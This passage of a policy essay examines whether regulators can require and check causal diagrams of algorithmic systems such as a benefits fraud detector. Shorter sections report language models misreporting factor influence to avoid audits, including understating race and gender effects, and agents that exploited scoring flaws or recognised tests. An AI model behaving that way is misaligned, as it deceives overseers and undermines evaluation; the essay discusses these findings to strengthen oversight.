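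Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the basic theory "stateless" because it assumes that using the same model always leads to the same data. This limits how well it fits the benefits system, where the two districts' accumulated finds affect what happens next. The theory also doesn't specify how a model changes its data. A causal diagram can show that mechanism, for example with an arrow from the score to recorded fraud, but it doesn't give the "quarter of a point" that determines where the scores settle.

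### Diagrams that allow circles

In a causal loop diagram, the drafter draws the feedback loop as a closed loop and marks each arrow with a plus or minus sign. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) explain these signs in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. A plus means the two variables change in the same direction when everything else stays equal, and a minus means they change in opposite directions. In their lending example, payments raise a group's average credit score, defaults lower it, and a higher score brings the group more loans.

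For East, the diagram might contain these links:

| Link | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past finds → checks | + | The system sends checks where it has found fraud |
| Checks → recorded fraud | + | Investigators find fraud only where they look |
| Recorded fraud → past finds | + | New findings join the record |
| Checks → actual fraud | − | Some people fear getting caught |
| Actual fraud → recorded fraud | + | There is more to find |

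The first three links form a *reinforcing* loop, in which more finds lead to more checks and so to more finds. A second loop runs from checks through actual fraud, recorded fraud and past finds back to checks. This loop is *balancing* because it has one minus sign. More checks eventually lead to fewer finds, and so to fewer checks. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and balancing if the number is odd.

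This notation makes the loop much more obvious than the unrolled version does, but it leaves out three things that decide the result:

- Size: the signs don't show whether deterrence outweighs the reinforcing loop.
- Delay: fraudsters might take three years to notice the extra checks.
- Accumulation: past finds pile up from year to year, but the diagram treats them like any other variable.

The two rules for dividing checks between the districts have the same reinforcing loop, even though East's share rises to 80% under one and stays at 60% under the other. A missing arrow is also harder to interpret in a causal loop diagram than in a standard causal diagram, because people who draw causal loop diagrams often leave out links they consider minor.

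Stock-and-flow diagrams fill some of these gaps. As Martin and colleagues describe them, a rectangle represents a quantity that accumulates, the "stock", and pipes with valves represent the processes that fill or drain it. East's past finds would be a stock of 12, with new findings flowing in and expired records flowing out. The modeller can get totals such as 22 and 32 only by adding equations to the diagram and simulating the system. The equations would require the supplier to disclose its rule for choosing claims and to estimate effects, such as deterrence, that it may know little about.

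### Drawing loops with the people affected

Suppliers may not know about some of the loops. Martin and colleagues propose that developers draw these diagrams together with the communities their systems affect, using a method called community-based system dynamics. They cite an American health tool that was supposed to find patients with complex needs but predicted their costs instead. Black patients had spent less on care because they had less access to it, so the tool underestimated their needs and excluded them from extra help. Martin and colleagues think developers would probably have avoided this if Black patients had helped define the problem. That is plausible, but their paper does not test it.

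Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues tried the method on diagnostic algorithms in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023). Seventy people modelled the racial wealth gap at an introductory conference workshop. Eight of those interested in the method later joined at least one of four monthly video calls about health, and only one came to all four.

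The participants nevertheless changed the model substantially. The organisers had started with the algorithm's accuracy as the outcome, and participants replaced it with the share of people with a condition who get effective treatment. They also pointed out that missed diagnoses and false alarms do different kinds of harm, so the organisers separated the two. Conversations about deaths from poor care led to a new part of the model in which bad experiences reduce trust, so fewer people come for screening and the algorithm gets less data to learn from. In the resulting simulations, improving the algorithm alone had only a limited effect on treatment.

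These changes are useful, and claimants might well make similar ones to the benefits diagram, such as adding an arrow from delayed payments to people giving up on benefits. But the participants were volunteers already interested in the method, and no second group built the model without them for comparison.

Evaluations of such workshops often rely on participants' opinions. The plan in *Using group model building to frame the commercial determinants of dietary behaviour*, for instance, includes a five-minute questionnaire on enjoyment, engagement, satisfaction and learning, which would not show whether the diagram was right. The method can also take a lot of time and money and produce models that nobody can act on, according to *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems*. *Understanding the links between human health, ecosystem health,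 and food systems* recommends using causal loop diagrams mainly to form hypotheses, because they are hard to quantify. An agency could therefore use a workshop to find omissions in a supplier's diagram, but it would need other evidence to confirm them.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) is the closest existing proposal to a filing on feedback loops. It describes a document, made up almost entirely of questions to answer in prose, that developers would update for as long as a system is in use. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward, but the reports also suit ordinary models that a supplier retrains on new data.

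Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. *Control* feedback is the system's response to what it observes, such as scoring a new claim. *Behaviour* feedback changes the system itself, as the annual retraining does. *Exogenous* feedback changes the world around the system, as when checks put honest people off claiming. The template has 26 fields in six sections:

| Section | Fields | What the benefits supplier would have to explain |
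|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner; dates; contact; other resources | Who runs the system, and how long this objective will apply |
| Optimisation intent | Goal; performance metrics; oversight metrics; known failure modes | What the system maximises, and what the agency monitors but leaves out of the objective |
| Institutional interface | Deploying agency; stakeholders; explainability; recourse | Whose work the system takes over, and how a claimant can contest a check |
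| Implementation | Reward; environment; measurement; algorithm; data flow; limitations; engineering tricks | How findings become training data, and which effects the model ignores |
| Evaluation | Test environment; results; validity; performance standards | Whether tests on past claims say much about real use |
| System maintenance | Reporting cadence; update triggers; change log | When the supplier will revise the report, and what has changed since the last version |

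Under "data flow" in the template, developers state how often they retrain the system, whether the data could have a sampling bias, and whether they reweight, filter or discard any of the data. An honest answer would reveal the problem in the two districts and whether the supplier had corrected it. Under "environment", developers explain which of the system's effects they have included in the optimisation and which they have left out. The template goes well beyond the EU AI Act's clause on feedback loops, which requires a remedy but not a full description.

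A Reward Report differs from a model card mainly in its change log, where developers record each update, the reason for it and what they learned from the previous version. In a hypothetical deployment of software that smooths motorway traffic, the developers record that they lengthened the simulated stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres because it was too short.

With help from Meta's team, Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The bot collected users' ratings of its answers for use in later training. The researchers point out that users reacted positively only about 4% of the time and rarely flagged problems, so Meta might be learning mostly from unusually good or bad answers.

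Other fields show how little an outside author can fill in. "Measurement details" is blank. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the bot, and the criteria for retraining were unclear. The "goal" field lists keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, or some mix of the two within safety limits, while "reward details" describes the reward as minimising safety risk. A reader can't tell from this what Meta trained the bot to maximise. The report includes two diagrams from Meta's paper, but they show processing steps and safety filters, not how the bot's answers might change what users say next. The change log has no history because BlenderBot 3 had not been updated as of January 2023.

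The idea for Reward Reports came from a white paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* summarises. The Reward Reports website offers a template and invites contributions, but it lists no agency or company that has adopted the reports. Meta helped with the BlenderBot 3 report, but that is far from adoption. An agency or company could be using the template without announcing it, but there is no record of a supplier maintaining a report through several years of retraining.

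Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), one of whom helped invent the reports, write in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that the reports fall short of tracking a system's performance on key metrics over time, and suggest adding standard tests and organised user feedback. They also discuss China's algorithm filing system, in which companies describe their designs in short written answers. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment examined the public part of Weibo's filing on its "hot search" list and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the contents. Companies could easily give similarly uninformative answers to prose questions about feedback.

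A causal diagram would make some vague answers harder to give. Without one, the benefits supplier could write under "environment" that "user behaviour may change over time". In an unrolled diagram, it would have to draw an arrow from this year's checks to next year's claimants or leave the arrow out, which would be a claim that there is no such effect.

The diagram would improve the change log too. Suppose the agency redesigns its case screen in 2028 and starts showing investigators the score. The supplier might log this as "improved case screen", or not log it at all because the model hasn't changed. A log of changes to the diagram's arrows would have to include "added: score → recorded fraud". The regulator could then see that the next training set will partly reflect investigators' reactions to the model.

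The supplier could document the loop by attaching a list of the arrows within one year and the arrows from that year to the next, along with four facts in prose: the rule that turns scores into checks, the number of checks in each district, how many of them the agency chose at random, and how long old findings stay in the training data. Replacing the whole report with a diagram would make little sense, because most of the 26 fields cover matters that arrows can't express.

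## Whether a filed diagram can be checked against the system

A supplier may draw its causal diagram carelessly or leave out an arrow that would cause it trouble, so a regulator needs a way to compare the diagram with the system and with what happens at the agency. The most direct proposal is Kareem and Çeliktaş's Causal Evidentiary Governance. A lender commits to a numbered version of its causal diagram before using a model. It labels each path from a protected characteristic, such as gender, to the loan decision as allowed or forbidden. Auditors then measure how often the forbidden paths change a decision.

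### How often forbidden paths change a decision

A *path-specific effect* is the part of a variable's effect that travels along chosen paths. To find it, an auditor changes the variable, lets the change pass only along those paths, and keeps everything on the other paths at its observed value. Kareem and Çeliktaş use this idea to define the Causal Harm Rate:

CHR = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[Ŷ<sub>i</sub>(a) ≠ Ŷ<sub>i</sub>(a′)]

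N is the number of people, and Ŷ<sub>i</sub>(a) is the decision about person i when the protected characteristic has the value a along the forbidden paths only. The bracket is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise, so the rate is the share of people whose decision the forbidden paths can change.

Suppose the fraud detector gives a claim one point for each blank box and two points if the claimant writes in a second language. It selects claims with at least four points. Writing in a second language also leads people to leave one more box blank. The agency labels the path through blank boxes as allowed, because it would check incomplete forms anyway, and labels the direct path from language as forbidden.

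| Claim | Points now | Language changed on the forbidden path only | Language changed on both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language, 3 blanks | 5, selected | 3, not selected | 2, not selected |
| Second language, 6 blanks | 8, selected | 6, selected | 5, selected |
| Official language, 2 blanks | 2, not selected | 4, selected | 5, selected |
| Official language, 1 blank | 1, not selected | 3, not selected | 4, selected |

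The forbidden path changes two of the four decisions, so the rate is 0.5. If the agency had labelled both paths forbidden, the rate would be 0.75. The labels therefore matter as much as the arrows, and under the proposal the audited institution commits to both.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, matched in aggregate to totals published by the Palestine Monetary Authority. Two experts independently proposed arrows from the variables that directly affect the loan decision and labelled each arrow as acceptable or not. Their agreement was 0.81 for the arrows and 0.74 for the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers settled disagreements by consulting supervisory guidance and academic work. The agreement is good, but the simulated world has only five variables, and two experts with similar training can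 make the same mistake.

The researchers then built four versions of this world and trained models on each:

| Version | What the researchers built in | Causal Harm Rate | Approved, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No direct effect of gender on approval | 0.012 | 32.1% and 25.5% |
| Allowed path | Gender affects debt and credit score, which affect approval | 0.000 | 32.1% and 25.5% |
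| Direct discrimination | Women have lower odds of approval than otherwise identical men | 0.430 | 45.0% and 16.3% |
| Proxy | Applicants over 55 have lower odds of approval | 0.386 | 30.6% and 20.9% |

Comparing approval rates would flag all four versions. The Causal Harm Rate flags only the last two, because the lender has declared the effect through debt and credit scores acceptable. It is unclear what the proxy result of 0.386 measures. In the published equations, gender doesn't affect age, so no path runs from gender through age to the decision.

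### What happens when the lender omits the arrow

In the version with direct discrimination, the researchers deleted the diagram's arrow from gender to the decision but left the discrimination in place. The measured rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012, the same as in the baseline.

The fall in the rate follows almost directly from how the rate is defined. Auditors send a change only along the forbidden paths in the lender's diagram, so if the diagram has none, they have nothing to measure. In the example of the four claims, a supplier could lower its rate from 0.5 to zero by leaving out the arrow from language to selection. Auditors can use the measure to find how much harm a declared path does, but not to check whether the supplier has declared every path.

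Adding a false arrow did much less damage, raising the rate only to 0.445. The researchers tried just one such arrow, but the result suggests that a regulator who relies on this measure should worry more about missing arrows than false ones.

Simulation suited this question because nobody knows the true diagram behind real loan records, so nobody can measure the error an omission causes there. But the Palestinian figures cover only the numbers of accounts and loans in each group. The researchers wrote the equations that link gender to credit scores and approvals, and they made the discrimination strong and put it in one place. The experiment doesn't show how the measure would perform if discrimination ran weakly along several paths, as it may in real lending.

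They also applied the measure to 1,000 real German loan records and got 0.204 for a direct path from sex to the decision, more than twice the 0.087 gap in approval rates. The larger figure may be the better one, but it depends on a diagram that these records can't confirm.

To guard against later changes, the proposal has the lender sign a record of each decision, attach a digital fingerprint of the diagram, and link the records so that an auditor can detect tampering. This assumes that the lender issues honest records to begin with. The records prove which diagram the lender had committed to on a given day, which is useful in a dispute, but they don't show that the diagram is correct.

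### What records alone can settle

A regulator without access to the system might try to test the diagram against the agency's records. This works for some claims. Suppose the records cover three facts about each local office: how thoroughly it investigates, how much fraud it records and how many staff it has. Several diagrams are possible:

- thoroughness → recorded fraud → staff
- staff → recorded fraud → thoroughness
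- thoroughness ← recorded fraud → staff
- thoroughness → recorded fraud ← staff

If the last diagram is right, thoroughness and staff numbers are unrelated across all offices but usually related among offices that record the same amount of fraud. The other three diagrams imply that the two are related across all offices but unrelated among offices that record the same amount of fraud. The regulator can therefore use the records to rule out either the last diagram or the other three, but not to choose among those three, however many offices it studies. Statisticians call diagrams like these three *equivalent*. It still matters a great deal which of them is right, because they differ on whether extra staff would lead to more findings or follow from them.

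Timing often helps determine which way an arrow runs. A claimant learns a first language before filling in a form, so the arrow between them can only run from the language to the form. Strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the effects can also help, but someone then has to defend them.

Records can never refute a diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables. Ten variables allow 3,628,800 such diagrams without cycles, one for each order of the variables, and all of them fit any set of records equally well.

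Hidden common causes are a further problem. Suppose investigators check a random sample of claims and record fraud in 8% of those with high scores and 2% of those with low scores. At least two explanations would produce identical records. Fraudsters may leave more boxes blank, so that actual fraud, which nobody observes directly, raises both the score and the rate of recorded fraud. Alternatively, 8% of both groups may be fraudulent, and investigators who see a low score may do a quick check and miss three quarters of the fraud. The diagram needs an arrow from score to recorded fraud only if the second explanation is right.

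Kareem and Çeliktaş account for hidden causes by adding a hypothetical one, increasing its strength, and repeating the estimate. In the version with direct discrimination, even the strongest hidden cause they tried left the lower end of the estimate at about 0.21, above their compliance limit of 0.05. This check is useful when a lender tries to explain away a high rate, but not when the rate is low because the diagram omits an arrow.

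### Changing inputs, removing parts and running trials

The agency could settle the question about scores by hiding them from a random half of its investigators. If low-scoring claims really contain less fraud, the gap between 8% and 2% will remain among those investigators. If the score was making them careless, the gap will disappear. Different arrows need different kinds of access:

| Arrow | What the tester changes | What the tester needs |
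|---|---|---|
| Blank boxes → selection | The number of blanks in a copy of a claim | The model |
| First language → blank boxes | The language of the form, for a random group of claimants | The agency's cooperation |
| Selection → recorded fraud | Which claims investigators check, by lottery | The agency's cooperation |
| Checks this year → who claims next year | How many checks similar districts get, at random | The agency's cooperation, and at least a year |

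A regulator could require the supplier to provide access to its model for the first of these tests, or an assessor could run the test at the supplier's office. The other tests depend on the agency, and the last is an experiment that would delay payments to some honest claimants.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a general procedure for finding arrows by experiment. The tester fixes all variables except two, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. If it responds under any setting of the fixed variables, the diagram needs an arrow from the changed variable to the other. In theory this finds every arrow among the chosen variables. Ten yes-or-no variables would require up to 23,040 comparisons, which a computer can handle if all ten are inside the software. The procedure can't be carried out in full if the diagram includes variables an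 agency can't set, such as a claimant's first language or whether a claimant commits fraud.

The procedure also covers objectives. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt how it chooses if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice usually slides the way it chooses to go, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts going left.

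A regulator could use the same idea to test what the fraud detector maximises. Engineers would build two simulations of the districts North and South, one in which checks in South drive away honest claimants and one in which they don't, and retrain the system in each. A system that maximises one year's findings picks North both times. One that maximises two years' findings picks South if checks deter people and North if they don't. If the system's choice changes between simulations, that choice depends on who claims next year, whatever objective the supplier filed.

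Kenton and colleagues test whether a variable matters to the system for its own sake by cutting the variable's effects on everything after it and checking whether the system still adapts to changes in it. They prove that the full procedure recovers the right diagram under certain assumptions, including that the system always finds its best policy and that the tester can change every mechanism in the model. A simulation comes closest to meeting these assumptions, but someone then has to show that the simulated claimants behave like real ones.

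The choice of variables in a diagram can mislead even a perfect tester. If a supplier rewards its system for the money it recovers, but the diagram includes only recorded fraud, the procedure will label recorded fraud as the objective. The regulator would get a clear result but miss that the system prioritizes large overpayments over small ones.

A correct graph can also be ambiguous. For example, rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks removes its incentive to change users' opinions only if the effects of past recommendations haven't shaped the predictions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the published diagram is the same in both cases, so a filing needs to state where any such prediction model came from.

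*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method as theoretical and points out that it doesn't define what counts as a mechanism. The same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on how the modeller writes it down. Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, wrote in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post that the work's main value is conceptual and that practical algorithms are "almost irrelevant" to it. A regulator should probably treat the method as a guide to designing experiments rather than a test to write into law.

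### Parts that cover for each other

Testing a system by removing one part at a time can miss a real cause. Suppose the detector selects any claim with at least four blank boxes and also any claim from a certain neighbourhood. A claimant from that neighbourhood leaves five boxes blank. If an auditor turns off either rule alone, the detector still selects the claim because of the other rule, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that neither rule mattered.

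Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, tackle this problem in recommender systems. Before the audit, the reviewers write what the paper calls an accountability contract. It states which result they are asking about, which parts they may switch off, who owns each part, and which later stages must run again. The auditor then runs the system with every combination of parts on and off. A part is responsible if switching it off changes the result, possibly after the auditor has switched off other parts that made no difference by themselves. Its degree of responsibility is

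ρ = 1/(1 + κ)

where κ is the smallest number of other parts that must be off. In the benefits example, κ is 1 for each rule, so each has a responsibility of one half.

Their own example concerns a user who was not shown the film *Mary Poppins*. Nine components proposed films, another step merged the lists, and a final ranking selected ten. One component never proposed *Mary Poppins*, and switching it off alone changed nothing. But after the auditors had switched off three others that also left the film out, switching off this one raised the film to sixth place, because the component had been supporting competing films. An auditor who checked only which components had proposed the film would not have suspected this one.

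Across 258,809 cases from three real datasets, checking one part at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible pairs of cases and parts. Li and colleagues reconstructed the recommenders from a public design, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in commercial products. A fraud detector might have fewer overlapping parts. Still, a supplier's report that "removing neighbourhood changed no decisions" would be weak evidence that neighbourhood is harmless.

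Rerunning the later stages also matters for the benefits agency, which can check only a fixed number of claims. If a change removes one claim from the list, another takes its place. A test that compares scores without redrawing the list would miss the claimant who was added.

The full method quickly becomes impractical as a system grows, because nine parts have 512 combinations and forty inputs have over a trillion. Li and colleagues also tried 128 random combinations per question, which found between 71% and 94% of the responsible pairs. But with nine parts, 128 is half of all the combinations of the other eight, so the same number of tries would do far worse on a system with forty inputs. The auditor would have to use the diagram to choose which inputs to test together, and so would again depend on the supplier's arrows.

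### How the choice of tests affects honesty

No regulator can test everything. Testing the arrows that the supplier has declared is the natural choice, but it can backfire, and *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers asked language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. They then changed a part several times, counted how often the answer changed, and penalized the model by the squared difference between that share and its rating.

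Suppose a part changes the answer half the time, and the model honestly reports 0.5. Three tests can't split evenly, so the honest report loses 0.083 points on average whenever someone checks it. If checkers pick parts in proportion to their reported importance, a report of zero avoids the check and loses nothing. If they pick parts without regard to the report, a report of zero loses 0.333 points on average when checked, so the honest report scores better.

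A bonus for completeness causes the opposite problem, because it can reward listing parts that have no influence. Suppose each reported part earns 0.2 points when checked. Reporting an influence of 0.3 for a part that has none loses only 0.09 points (0.3 squared), for a net gain of 0.11.

Zhang and colleagues calculated which reports would earn a simulated reporter the highest reward. When the report determined which parts were checked, the reporter falsely reported zero for 36.9% of the factors. It always reported truthfully when the choice of checks didn't depend on the report. Reserving 10% of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the report made about 98% of reports truthful.

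Real models followed these incentives almost perfectly when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report, but much less when they had to work out the best report from a description of the rules. The study is therefore better evidence about the incentives than about how language models usually behave. But it also found that, on questions about social bias, models often understated the influence of details such as race and gender.

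The same incentive applies to companies, up to a point. A supplier that declares an arrow from neighbourhood to selection invites tests, questions and perhaps bad press, which it might avoid by leaving the arrow out. If the regulator praises diagrams with many arrows, the supplier can add some that it doesn't believe in. Companies can also pay lawyers to work out the consequences of an audit rule, something the language models in the study often failed to do for themselves.

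But companies differ from these models in ways that could make the problem better or worse. A regulator can fine a supplier for a false filing, and an employee can report one. An honest company doesn't lose points because a test came out slightly off. It may also leave things out through ignorance, which changing the incentives won't fix by itself. And Zhang and colleagues gave each model the list of parts to rate, whereas a supplier writes its own list, so random checks of the listed variables can't find one that it left out.

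A regulator should therefore draw up its own list of possible arrows and test some of them at random. It can compile the list from the fields the model receives, the agency's databases and suggestions from caseworkers. The one-year diagram of the benefits system has ten variables and twelve arrows, so an auditor who tested only the declared arrows would never check the 33 pairs of variables that the supplier left unconnected.

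Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study suppliers through theorems and experiments with models, not observations of firms. They ask when a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can set terms that exclude every supplier that breaks a rule and admit every supplier that follows it. They prove that this is possible only if every mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rule.

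Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a fraud detector must find at least 75% of fraud in each of two districts. One model finds all of it in East and 60% in West, and another does the reverse, so neither passes. A supplier that picks one of the two models at random for each claim finds 80% of fraud in each district on average, and passes without improving either model. Checklists with separate tests often have this weakness. An entry in the filing stating how the system chooses between models would at least reveal the random choice.

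### Can a diagram separate ethnicity from its effects?

Causal diagrams assume *modularity*, which means that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this assumption fails for categories such as sex and race. Their objection would apply even if regulators had unlimited access to the system.

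Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department. An analyst can then hold the department fixed, change the applicant's sex and call any resulting change in admission direct discrimination.

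Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the pattern of who studies mathematics is part of what sex means in society. They compare it to religion, where belief in the resurrection is part of what Catholicism is, rather than a cause or effect of someone's being Catholic. If women applied to study mathematics as often as men, sex would mean something different and might affect admissions differently. An answer about that imagined world may not tell us whether the real university discriminated.

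They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. That would be unkind and irrational, but it would not be wrong in the distinctive way sex discrimination is, because earlobes don't have the social meaning that sex does. They argue that an analyst who strips sex of all its social consequences has removed what anti-discrimination law is concerned with.

The objection applies to the arrow from ethnic origin to neighbourhood in the benefits diagram. If living in certain districts is part of what it means to belong to a group in that city, it is unclear what an auditor would measure by changing a claimant's ethnic origin while keeping her neighbourhood the same. The Causal Harm Rate depends on being able to separate the two. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) makes the related criticism that path-specific methods also assume someone already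 knows the right graph.

Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, argues that many tests for discrimination change a signal of race rather than race itself. For instance, a researcher might send employers identical applications under different names, which doesn't require anyone to imagine a person with a different race but an otherwise identical life. Weinberger accepts that which signals count as signals of race is partly a sociological and moral question.

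Other replies change the model. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024), the analyst asks what else about a person's background would have been different if the category had been different. This avoids having to isolate the category from everything connected to it. *modeling discrimination* treats race as a summary of more detailed social facts and has the modeller state which facts make it up. It also quotes an audit of language models on how hard it is to define what it would mean to change a model's perception of race "in isolation from other factors".

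Weinberger's reply is the most useful for a filing, because the system receives a name, an address and the number of boxes left blank, rather than a claimant's ethnicity as a whole. An engineer can change each of these inputs. The objection doesn't affect such tests, or arrows such as the one from a visible score to recorded fraud. It undermines a filing that reports "the direct effect of ethnic origin" as a single number and treats everything else as nondiscriminatory. Suppliers should file the concrete variables, and a court or legislature should decide which of their effects amount to discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably also want the filing to include a diagram of what makes up the category, since they support making such assumptions explicit.

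### Stated and learned objectives

Another objection is that a diagram of the training objective describes what the supplier rewarded, and the trained model may have learned something else. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction with a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Similarly, a training process may adapt to a change in the world while the finished model, whose rule is fixed, does not. A test that includes retraining is therefore evidence about the training process, so the regulator needs separate tests of the model the agency uses.

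For a narrow scoring system, the gap is usually manageable. The fraud detector turns forty fields into one number, and its rule stays the same until the next January. It may have learned an accidental pattern that its objective gives no reason to expect, such as scoring claims filed on Mondays differently. An engineer can find this by changing the weekday in a few thousand claims and comparing the scores. The detector doesn't make plans, and it can affect the agency only through its scores.

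General-purpose agents are much harder to check. Developers train them in several phases with different objectives, such as predicting text, pleasing human raters and completing tasks, so a diagram with one objective would be a simplification. In 2025 and 2026, evaluators repeatedly found agents that exploited flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing what the developer wanted, and some of these habits carried over to other tasks. A reviewer with a diagram of the objective might have predicted the cheating during training, but not where else it would appear. Some models also recognised that they were probably in a test, so good behaviour in tests is less reassuring.

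Suppose the benefits agency replaced its detector with an agent that reads case files, writes to claimants and decides whom to investigate. The supplier could still file a diagram showing how it trained the agent and how the agent's findings are used as training data, and a regulator could check parts of it. But nobody could list everything the agent might do, or test more than a small share of the situations it would meet. The regulator would have to infer the agent's goals from its behaviour, both in tests and on real claims.

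## Whether non-specialists can use and criticise causal diagrams

Most of the tests that could expose a false diagram require access to the model or the agency's cooperation. A caseworker, a council member or a claimant's lawyer may have neither, but they could still help if they can find faults by reading the filed diagram. Psychologists and economists have studied how untrained people use causal diagrams. Their experiments cover four tasks, and someone who can do one of them may well fail at another:

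- *Reading an arrow.* A council member sees an arrow from blank boxes to selection and understands that blanks can affect which claims investigators check.
- *Deciding with a diagram's help.* A procurement officer uses the diagram to choose between two contract terms.
- *Rejecting a wrong diagram.* An official compares the diagram with the agency's records and concludes that it can't be right.
- *Noticing an omission.* A caseworker realises that the diagram should include claimants' first language and doesn't.

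The case for requiring causal diagrams assumes that the people who receive them can criticise them by rejecting wrong diagrams and noticing omissions. Most of the experiments test decision-making instead.

### Reading an arrow

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) gave nearly 600 American online workers three questions about invented situations, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Some participants saw a diagram and others read the same information as text.

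| Situation | Structure | Correct with diagram | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches that speed up a conveyor belt | Two causes of one effect | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Coloured lights that make robots play music | Several causes, some with two effects | 81.1% | 69.4% |
| Aliens that plant thoughts in each other's minds | A chain | 70.2% | 78.6% |

Most people could therefore read a small diagram after brief instructions. In a pilot with 108 people, longer instructions made no difference. The robots, which gave readers the most effects to keep track of, were the only case where the diagram had a clear advantage over text.

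People with a diagram had the most trouble with the chain. In it, a thought passes from the alien Vop to Ker and then to Ogg, and each step works 90% of the time. The best way to make Ogg think of ice cream is to plant the thought in Ker, because planting it in Vop works only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Yet 23% of the people with a diagram chose Vop. The benefits diagram has a similar chain from first language through blank boxes to selection. An official who made the same mistake would expect too much from measures at the start of the chain, such as translating the form.

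People could answer all three questions from the arrows shown. They didn't have to understand that a missing arrow is also a claim, or follow a path against the arrows. An official would have to do both to work out why neighbourhood stays useful to the fraud detector after the agency centralises its investigations.

### Deciding with a diagram's help

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked 1,718 people to advise Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight. She could take a 30-minute walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted diet as the right answer because it affects weight most directly. A third of the participants got no help, a third got a diagram of what affects weight, and a third got the same information as text.

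The researchers then asked 582 people how Bob, who has type 2 diabetes, could avoid needing insulin. They expected most participants to know little about managing diabetes, though 23 had the disease.

In *It's Complicated*, Kleinberg and Marsh asked 263 people several questions about weight. One group saw a large diagram covering all the questions, a second saw a small diagram with only the causes relevant to each question, and a third saw no diagram.

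In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about weight, diabetes and retirement savings, and had them explain their answers.

| Experiment | Topic and readers | Correct without a diagram | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Diabetes, people without type 2 diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
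| Zheng and colleagues | Diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Kleinberg and Marsh | Weight, small diagram | 68.3% | 84.1% |
| Kleinberg and Marsh | Weight, large diagram | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues | Weight, diabetes and savings | 61.6% | 50.1% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that diagrams help people who are new to a topic and hinder those with experience of it. If that is true, diagrams could hinder a benefits agency's caseworkers, who know a lot about claims. But the direct evidence is weak. Among the 23 people with type 2 diabetes, 8 of the 13 without a diagram answered correctly, compared with 5 of the 10 with one. One more correct answer in the diagram group would have almost removed the difference.

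The results for weight and for newcomers to diabetes are much firmer, and both were replicated when the researchers repeated the experiments with 887 other people. The diagram also made people less sure of their answers about weight and more sure of their answers about diabetes. But the two questions differ in more than familiarity, because nearly nine in ten people got the weight question right without help, which left a diagram little room to improve. People who read the same information as text did about as badly as those who saw the diagram, with 82.7% correct, so the drawing itself did not cause the lower scores.

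Kleinberg and Marsh offer a different explanation, that readers struggle to tell which part of a diagram matters. Their small diagrams helped even on the familiar topic of weight. In a follow-up with 253 people, accuracy was 75.7% when they coloured the relevant path orange within the large diagram, compared with 61.5% for the plain version. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, reviews later work by the same two researchers, in which as few as one or two irrelevant variables made a small diagram less useful.

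A filing has to serve readers with different questions, and the supplier can't know in advance which path in a causal diagram a council member or a lawyer will care about. A regulator could extract a small diagram for each question, but whoever does this has already done much of the reader's thinking.

Small diagrams can also influence people's decisions. Kleinberg and Marsh asked what Daniel, who cooks and watches television at weekends, should do about his weight. Without a diagram, 96% of participants advised him to add vegetables to his recipes. Another group saw a short chain leading from food advertisements through diet to weight, and 55% of them told him to fast-forward through the advertisements. A supplier could exploit this by filing a diagram that leads from claimants' carelessness through blank boxes to selection. Officials might then try to change how people fill in the form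 instead of asking the supplier to stop counting blank boxes.

### Larger diagrams and loops

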